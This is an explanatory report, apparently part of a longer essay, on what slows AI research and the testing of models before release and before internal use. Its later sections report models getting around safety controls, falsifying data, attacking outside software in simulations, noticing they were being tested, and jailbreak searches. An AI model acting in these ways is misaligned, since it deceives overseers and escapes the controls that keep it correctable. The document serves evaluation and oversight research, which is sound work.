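Shi and colleagues save compute within each task by stopping an agent once the outcome looks clear. In one example, an agent had correctly fixed a bug by step 23 but kept testing until step 45. Their software learns from earlier runs to recognize signs of success or failure, such as an agent repeating the same edit and getting the same error. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and removed 26% of the steps. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average. Across three benchmarks, it removed 13% to 26% of steps.

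Most of these savings apply to ranking models that differ by a fair amount, but a research team often wants to detect a small gain. Under the assumptions of the 969-question example, a team using 100 randomly chosen questions can reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more. Well-chosen questions do better, but an error of 2% is still close to the three-point gain in that example. Perlitz and colleagues also found that models next to each other in a ranking often swapped places even when the test included every question. A team can therefore use short tests to discard bad ideas, but it still needs a long test to confirm a small gain.

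When a test includes training, researchers mostly save compute by measuring less. PaperBench has a version that grades an agent's code without running it, which cuts the cost to about $4,200 but doesn't check whether the code reproduces the original paper's results. Researchers can also do all the training in advance. NAS-Bench-101 (2019) used more than 100 years of chip time to train a large set of model designs and record how well each performed. Researchers can now look up the results for any of these designs instead of training it.

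### Why cheaper tests are not always faster

Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, but they still had to pay for every run. If an agent uses the full 24 hours allowed for each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, the benchmark takes 75 days when the agent attempts them one at a time and 24 hours when it attempts them all at once. Adding more machines can't reduce the time below 24 hours.

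Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has reported cost and time per task separately. Average costs ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. Average times, counting only the time spent generating text, ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet took longer than the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 because it wrote more. At these speeds, enough copies of a model working in parallel could finish most short tasks within minutes, though longer tasks would raise the minimum evaluation time.

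Some ways of saving compute barely shorten an evaluation, or even lengthen it. Flash-HELM's stages run one after another, and a model that ranks near the top may go through all five, ending with the full benchmark. Stopping agents early shortens some runs, but if all the tasks run at once, the evaluation still takes as long as the longest run. In Shi and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified, about two thirds of runs continued to the end.

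Scoring can also take a larger share of the schedule than of the compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models, the largest reasoning model of which took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. One stage of training after the main run took about two days, including about 12 hours for evaluation, merging models and confirming which checkpoint to use. Those 12 hours were a quarter of the stage but less than 1% of the 56 days.

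Training the test models usually takes longer than evaluating them. For its 2025 report, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The researchers imagined that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. They expected small experiments to speed up most, because writing the code for them takes longer than running them. Some also thought AI could save time by monitoring experiments constantly and stopping unpromising ones early.

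The *LinMix* figures show how long it might take to test a single idea. A test model with 100 million parameters needs almost two hours on one chip. The billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on 16 chips, and the four-billion-parameter model about 53 hours on 32. Trying an idea at all three sizes, one after another, would take about 70 hours, plus the time for scoring. If each idea depended on the result of the last, a team could test only about ten a month, however quickly AI wrote the code. The team could use more chips to shorten each run, until it reached the limit that Trammell describes, where some computations have to wait for others. It could also skip the largest size for all but the most promising ideas, and accept that some small-scale gains would later turn out not to be real.

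## Research results that are slow or hard to judge

A team can have a benchmark score for a new idea within hours and still not know whether the idea is good. The score may not measure what users care about, or the benefit may appear only in a much larger model or after months of use. Sometimes a person has to understand the work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. These delays slow the testing of ideas during research, and extra chips do little to shorten most of them.

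### When scores and real value come apart

Researchers use benchmark scores as proxies for what they want but can't easily measure. A bug fix can pass the tests in SWE-bench and still not satisfy the people who maintain the project. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. A new training method might therefore raise a model's score by ten points without making the model write any more code that maintainers would use. To check, the team would have to ask maintainers to read the code.

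The mismatch tends to grow once people start optimizing for the score, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in response to a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress, reports that developers can't train on a popular benchmark's own questions but pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks practically identical. A rising score is then weaker evidence that the model has become more useful.

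A training method is less likely to score well by accident on several different benchmarks than on one. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would make small models behave better. The improvement generalized when the agents optimized for three to five benchmarks from different sources, but not when they optimized for a single one. Using more benchmarks means that every idea takes more testing.

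An idea can also help in ways that nobody thought to measure. Interconnects gives the example of Tülu 3, an open language model. Its developers added a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions, and the data also improved its mathematics and reasoning. A team or AI agent that scored only instruction-following would have undervalued the dataset.

### A forecast with two kinds of judgment

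Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) builds this problem into a forecast. Bodkin adapted a model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, with help from Claude Fable 5.2. In Bodkin's version, progress goes through three steps:

1. Researchers run small experiments. Better judgment about which experiments to run produces larger gains.
2. They try the best small-scale result in a large run. *Transfer* is the share of the gain that survives.
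3. The large model goes into real use. *Validity* is how far the higher score reflects real value.

As a hypothetical example, suppose small experiments find a 10-point gain on a benchmark, 60% of that gain carries over to a large model, and half of the large model's gain reflects real improvement for users. The large model then scores 6 points higher, but users get only 3 points' worth of improvement. If AI doubled the gains from small experiments and the percentages stayed the same, users would get 6 points' worth. But if the extra gains came from exploiting flaws in the benchmark, a smaller share would reflect real improvement, and users might be no better off.

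Bodkin treats skill at improving transfer and validity as separate parts of research taste. AI can learn about transfer fairly quickly, because a large run shows whether a small gain has survived. Validity is harder to learn, because real value is difficult to measure, models can game the scores, and some answers come only from real-world use. Bodkin therefore assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgment of transfer improves by 3 standard deviations and its judgment of validity by only 0.5. A researcher one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of researchers.

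With these rates and no deliberate slowdown, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives in February 2029 in the model. TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If judgment of validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027.

Changing only the assumed rate at which AI learns to judge real value moves the forecast by 20 months. The difference isn't larger, even though one rate is six times the other, because the rates are per year of progress at the 2025 pace, not per calendar year. At 0.5 standard deviations a year, gaining 3 standard deviations takes six such years, which would fit into 18 calendar months if AI made research four times faster.

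Both rates are assumptions, and Bodkin supports the lower one with an argument about feedback rather than a measurement. The 20 months show how sensitive the forecast is to validity, but they are not an estimate of the delay slow feedback will cause.

### The argument for slow, real-world feedback

Reed goes further than Bodkin and argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence outside coding. On this view, AI gets good at what it can practice. Coding is unusual because the internet is full of actual code, but it has only descriptions of most other work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

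Reed argues that more efficient learning would not solve the problem, because for many tasks the relevant data does not exist yet. A company working in isolation also couldn't tell whether its models were improving. For example, it might have a benchmark for choosing drone designs but no way to check which design would help an army most. Its models' scores would keep rising without matching gains in ability, which is the "Goodhart Singularity" of the title. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put models to work throughout the economy and learn from the results.

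If that is right, testing before release matters more than it otherwise would, because it delays feedback that only customers can provide.

One reply is that developers can simulate the missing experience. A model could run thousands of simulated companies in the time a real one takes to open an office. Simulation works well when people know the rules, as in board games, and developers can check a simulated machine against a few physical experiments. Reed answers that markets depend on the choices of millions of people, which nobody can collect before people make them. This objection seems good for business or politics but weaker for much of engineering.

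Developers could also gather real experience in parallel. A million copies of a model, each working for one week, would collect more than 19,000 years of experience. That could be enough for tasks with quick outcomes, such as handling customer complaints. It helps much less with a drug trial or a company's long-term strategy, because even if a million copies begin two-year projects on the same day, the first results still arrive two years later. Gathering experience this way also depends on customers agreeing to share their data, as Reed points out.

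The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), arguing that AI research itself has plenty of measures that researchers can check. These include how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. AI would not need practice in every profession to get better at AI research, and better learning methods tend to help everywhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images.

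Patel also quotes Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is choosing a metric that models can't game. Patel's examples partly support this, because a result can be easy to verify but slow to get. Scoring predictions of unseen text takes little time. But Patel also suggests testing whether an AI that had seen only text from before 1700 could work out general relativity, which would require training a new model from scratch for every method tested.

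Reed and Patel are partly discussing different questions. Patel's measures are a good reason to think that AI research can speed up without waiting for customers, but a weaker reason to think that the resulting models will be good at jobs whose results nobody has measured. Reed doubts that even a very good learning algorithm would make models good at those jobs, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to develop the algorithm. Patel's unfamiliar video games might supply some of that variety, and new ones are easy to make.

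### How good AI is at judging research

AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks of this kind. But it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI can direct research. In it, 20 models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems by designing an experiment, reading the results, and designing the next one. A separate coding agent did all the implementation, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempt on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It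 cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert.

But scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, and the scores were not very noisy. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn made a harder version that hid the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since the human experts could see their scores.

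These results are relevant to Bodkin's assumption that judgment of validity improves much more slowly. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when scores were visible and about 9 times as efficient when they were hidden. Hiding the scores made both models worse, but the newer model had improved at least as much on this harder version. If the same were true of research in general, Bodkin's earlier date would be more plausible than the later one. However, two models and four problems are limited evidence, and each problem had a clean measure of success even when the score was hidden, which real research may lack.

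The same study found weaknesses that matter even when scores are visible. The best human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the research literature.

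Chen and colleagues show that AI can make progress on research when it gets quick feedback. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten measurable problems in the behavior of small models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements held up on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

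The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours to come up with an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is.

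Chen and colleagues warn that progress could be slower on harder problems, because some failures appear only after an agent has been working for days. Five agents can train 150 methods in 15 hours if each method takes 30 minutes, but they would need 60 days if each test took two days.

One way to save time would be to predict which experiments will fail and skip them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on this too, using 1,173 past experiments. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

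### When experts have to decide

For some questions, expert opinion is the only available measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again.

Expert judgment was itself an unreliable measure. Before discussion, experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time for judgments in which the experts had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. They estimated this by randomly sampling scores from researchers who had not been part of the original discussion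 and checking whether those scores favored the same proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. Most others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Fable 5 and were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

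The gap between models and people may also be smaller than it looks. The human labels came after a discussion, which the models did not have, and the researchers kept the cases where people felt most sure. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the models may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the experts.

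Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the whole exercise took about 90 hours of expert time. Ten people could do that in a little over a working day. For this kind of judgment, noise in the experts' answers is a bigger problem than the time they take, though more reliable answers would take longer.

Judging research proposals by waiting to see what researchers later publish is even slower. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models covered similar topics but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. An original idea would score badly on this test even if it were good. But when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they rated the AI ideas that no human paper shared lowest.

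In political science, by contrast, the weakness seems to be in choosing questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The two studies cover different fields and measure success differently, so it is too early to say which part of research taste will hold AI back longest.

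AI agents have also had trouble producing complete research. In a 2026 study, two agents wrote research papers and reviewers rejected both. Two rejections are weak evidence, since many human-written papers are also rejected. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, reports that his group's tests of agents on open-ended research found limits in their creativity and judgment, but that developers may soon overcome these limits.

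### Whether people can keep up

Human review has already limited coding at Anthropic, and it might limit research too, even if AI's judgment improves. Narayanan thinks many software companies and teams have basically reached the point where AI writes nearly all of their code. He reports that they ship software moderately faster, but it remains unclear how much better the results are for users. They are also having problems with code quality, long-term maintenance and burnout.

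Even if the share of faulty work stayed the same, doubling a team's output would double the number of mistakes for reviewers to find. Mistakes in research may also be harder to spot than mistakes in software. Bad code often fails a test or breaks a product, while a wrong conclusion from an experiment can go unnoticed as other researchers build on it.

How much of the agents' work people need to read depends on whether they trust the scores. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a short paper to explain each of their 1,601 methods to people. At half an hour per paper, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read them all, but only an afternoon to read the papers on the winning method for each of the ten problems. Reading only those ten is reasonable when the benchmarks are good, but without a trustworthy score, somebody has to read far more to find what is worth keeping.

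Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because AI will take over tasks that someone can specify clearly, leaving people the essential work between those tasks. He thinks this is good because it keeps people in control. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while the collective progress of science has slowed by most measures. People can recognize real progress only in retrospect, although they can count papers immediately.

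A developer could speed up research by not waiting for that kind of certainty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger for safety research, where AI agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with a serious error that neither they nor the people checking it had found. The developer would then go ahead on schedule, believing the model was safe.

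## How long testing before release takes

Before releasing a model to customers, a developer tests what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold up. Developers often do not publish how long this whole process takes. Most published figures cover only testing by outside organizations, which since 2025 have had between three days and four weeks to try a model before release. Testing mainly delays access for customers, not for the developer's own researchers.

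### What happens before a release

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. Two system cards from September 2026 describe this testing in detail. One is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the other is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

Both companies ran automated capability tests in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Like research benchmarks, these tests mostly need compute, but they take at least as long as the longest attempt. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without expert guidance. Astra, which could split the work among up to 64 subagents, succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another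 12 hours to adapt its attack.

Expert red-teaming takes people's time, which extra chips can't replace. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defense to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it had helped. In another exercise, biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans, which took more time.

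An alignment assessment looks for behavior such as deception or breaking rules, and much of it needs only compute. For example, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor then flagged 34 serious cases of misbehavior for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Real use can provide evidence that simulations may miss, but that evidence accumulates only as people use the model. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught rare cases of the model getting around safety controls. The company considered its alignment evidence somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for the earlier Mythos 5 because staff had used the new model less, and more chips would not have made up for the missing use.

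Testers also attack the safeguards, mainly by searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. One part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the models that wrote the attacks. 10,000 GPUs could finish that part in 20 hours if the work divided perfectly among them. The search found new jailbreaks, so OpenAI changed the safeguards and continued testing. Four private red-teaming companies also searched for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

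This cycle of attacks and fixes has to run in order, though each fix can be quick. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two examples from earlier OpenAI products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent over repeated rounds of testing. When fixes are that fast, the total time depends mostly on how long testers take to find each weakness and how many rounds they need.

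Finally, staff have to write up the results, and someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal report on safeguards goes to a safety advisory group, which makes a recommendation, and company leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The published system card can still contain mistakes. Nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some of the model's scores on health tests because it had set up the tests wrongly.

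### Keeping slow work off the schedule

Developers can do some of the slowest work before the model exists. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Researchers had already finished the 30-day laboratory experiment behind the test, so OpenAI only had to compare Astra's predictions with the recorded results. Developers can also reuse data on human performance. For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared its model with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had evaluated since 2018.

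Developers can also save time by assuming a model has a dangerous capability and adding safeguards before testing is complete. OpenAI treated Astra as having "High" biological capability and added the safeguards it requires at that level, while noting that laboratory studies might later change that judgment. Such studies are hard to speed up because they measure whether a model helps people with real experiments. With the safeguards in place, OpenAI could release Astra without waiting for the studies.

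Developers also skip tests they expect to learn little from, so a shorter list of tests does not always mean less careful testing. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, for models that do not advance the frontier. It also dropped a set of automated AI research tests for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

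### Reported durations

The best-known figures come from an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of testing before its release in 2023, while testers had just days for o3.

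But METR had more time with o3. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of published testing times, lists METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini as lasting 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own. The compilation is useful but not authoritative, since miclchen made it with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the entries.

The table adds more recent figures. For Claude Mythos Preview, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports only when AISI published its findings, so AISI may have had the model for longer. The GPT-5.6 figure is for a limited preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The public release came on July 9, according to Forkast.

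| Model and release date | Who tested | Reported time | What the clock measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months | Testing before release | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | First access to release; testing continued afterwards | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to the end of testing | miclchen |
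| o3, April 2025 | Staff and other groups | "Just days" | Time allowed for evaluations | *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Length of METR's work | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Active testing; access began four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Length of testing | miclchen |
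| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Testing window | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology tests on two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | 6 days | Announcement to published findings | The Star |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Trusted partners | 13 days | Limited preview to public release | OpenAI and Forkast |
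| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access to the model | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing period, with high-speed access for two days | OpenAI |

The figures fall sharply after GPT-4 and GPT-4o but show no steady decline since. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and two working weeks with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Outside groups tested many other models for which no dates were published, so the true trend could be different. The latest Google entry in miclchen's list is from February 2024, when outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

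Testing time for a single model can also vary depending on which testing is counted. Outside red-teamers had access to GPT-4o for about two and a half months before release. But Windows Central describes a report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test it, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before the team had run its tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers, which is longer than most of these testers had. Of the outside testers given access since then, only METR, with GPT-5, could have had that long.

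Some outside review happens after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and METR then reviewed two versions of the company's report on the model's risk of sabotage, dated February 11 and March 3. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It accepted that conclusion too, but found the original evidence inadequate and relied partly on evidence that had emerged since the release.

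### What testers can do with the time

Testers can do much less in a week if their access to the model is tightly limited. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days where they had once had weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of requests it would accept. Testers soon reached the cap and could not run large evaluations before release.

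Such limits matter most for rare behavior. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester limited to 100 runs would have about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once, and one with 1,000 runs would have about an 82% chance. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so even a very small test would have caught it. Apollo needed far more runs to measure Astra, the newer model, and high-speed access let it finish them within three days.

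Testers also need to see more than an ordinary customer does. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR used its ten days of access to run a few tests of its own. Sharing results this way lets an outside group form an opinion faster, but the group then has to trust figures it did not produce.

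Most of this access depends on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because they have to stay on good terms with the companies. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, reportedly the first time it had left the institute out.

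Governments may gain more control over release schedules. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, teiss reports. In Britain, the minister for AI has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

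### How often new models appear

Developers now release models at intervals shorter than many testing windows. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, which puts them about 16 days apart on average. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 19 days after Astra.

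Release dates are a poor guide to how long testing takes. Tests of different models can overlap, so models released every 16 days may each have been tested for longer than that. Related models can also share much of the work. OpenAI reported its results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's system card, and skipped the most demanding biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below an older model on the easier ones.

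Frequent releases still put pressure on testers, especially when several developers want help at once. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before OpenAI released Astra. METR, AISI and SecureBio have all tested models from more than one company, and any of them could have to choose between models or give each less attention. More chips would help with automated testing, but someone still has to design new tests and interpret the results.

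New tests can take a long time to prepare. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built from serious software flaws that were not yet public. His team would have had to buy each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. If a developer commissions such a test only after finishing a model, building the test could take longer than running it.

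### Whether short testing is thorough testing

Short testing periods show that developers can cut testing when they want to release sooner. They are much weaker evidence that a thorough test could be done in the same time. A tester who has three days and reports after three days may have stopped only because time ran out.

Apollo received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release and declined to give a formal assessment, because developing the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Apollo finished its tests of Astra, but did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing window was short and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. More time might not have helped with the second problem.

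When Astra came out, AISI also had not finished testing whether people could effectively monitor the model when it worked as an agent. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra had attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not explicitly forbid using the internet. AISI was still investigating whether Astra did so because it recognized that the projects were fake. On September 28, 25 days after the release, AISI published a fuller account, reporting that Astra attacked outside projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

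A person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 told Windows Central that testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months after they began. A one-week test might have missed them. But this is one person's account, and today's testers have better tools and know more about what to look for, so not every model will necessarily need two months.

In response to the 2025 reports, OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This probably explains part of the fall in testing time. OpenAI's automated attackers can now search for jailbreaks around the clock, and the company says that newer attackers find more jailbreaks with the same amount of compute. It can also rerun every known jailbreak on each new model. In 2022 and 2023, people probably had to do much more of this work by hand.

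Some of the time saved came from skipping tests rather than automating them. OpenAI had committed to checking whether a model becomes more dangerous after extra training on specialized material, such as biology. The *Financial Times* found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI responded that no rule required such tests and that it had been open about its methods.

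Testing earlier checkpoints also shortens the wait after training. Anthropic's biology experts could start before the final version of Mythos 5.1 was ready because they mostly worked with an earlier one, which lacked the usual safeguards. But later training can change the model. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model, while OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgment on both the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. That seems a reasonable compromise for capabilities, which tend to build up gradually. Results on safeguards and alignment probably go out of date sooner, because developers often adjust both late in training.

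A longer testing window would also leave some questions open. METR does not think an ordinary test before release can establish whether a model has merely learned to avoid getting caught, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company long before its release.

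## Whether developers wait for tests before using a model themselves

A new model can start speeding up AI research as soon as a developer's staff and their agents are allowed to use it, even if customers never get it. Testing before internal use therefore slows research more directly than testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both review models before internal use, and OpenAI halted parts of its own work three times in 2026 over safety problems. Even so, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

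### How far ahead the internal models are

In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton estimated how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, using a chart from METR's assessment of the company. The chart shows each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Brinton compared the internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found the internal ones ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Claude Fable.

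The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. If a smaller research team had a model earlier, that team's lead over the public was larger than Brinton's average.

A 5-point lead would be three months if the index rose by 20 points a year, and two months if it rose by 30. METR estimates that the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so a 5-point lead now represents about half as much time as it would have earlier. As a rough check, most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February, more than a month before the company announced the model in April.

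Developers' internal models may move further ahead of their public ones. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that when progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months represents a larger difference in capability. Patel also expects the lead to lengthen, because preparing a model for public release slows research. A release requires filters against dangerous requests, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work, and extra training in skills such as making slides, which a model doing AI research doesn't need. A developer racing to build better AI therefore gains time by keeping its best model to itself.

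Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees already doubt that their companies' best models should be released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that people inside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. If a developer did keep its models internal, its pace would depend on the checks before internal use and no longer on testing before release.

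Patel and Brinton both argue that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. Patel reasons that monitoring too weak to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon would also miss a model tampering with its successor's training data. The argument is strong for models that might act against their developers' wishes. It is weaker for misuse, because a developer can vet its staff but not millions of customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use as the greater concern for misaligned behavior, judging catastrophic harm from known or situation-dependent misalignment less likely in external use.

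### Checks before internal use

OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. How much the first review slows research depends on how long it takes and how much more the new model would help than the previous one.

OpenAI's requirements also become stricter as models become more dangerous. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards even during development for models at the "Critical" level. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model to reach that level, which made the rule relevant to the company's daily work. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and work out how to exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

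Anthropic's *Risk Report* also describes a review process before internal deployment, along with controls that apply once staff are using a model. These include sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), classifiers that block some actions, reviews of code changes, and monitoring for problems afterwards. With such controls, a developer can let staff use a model while still collecting evidence about its behavior. The developer then waits less but accepts more risk. Anthropic has also committed to trying a fixed 14-day waiting period.

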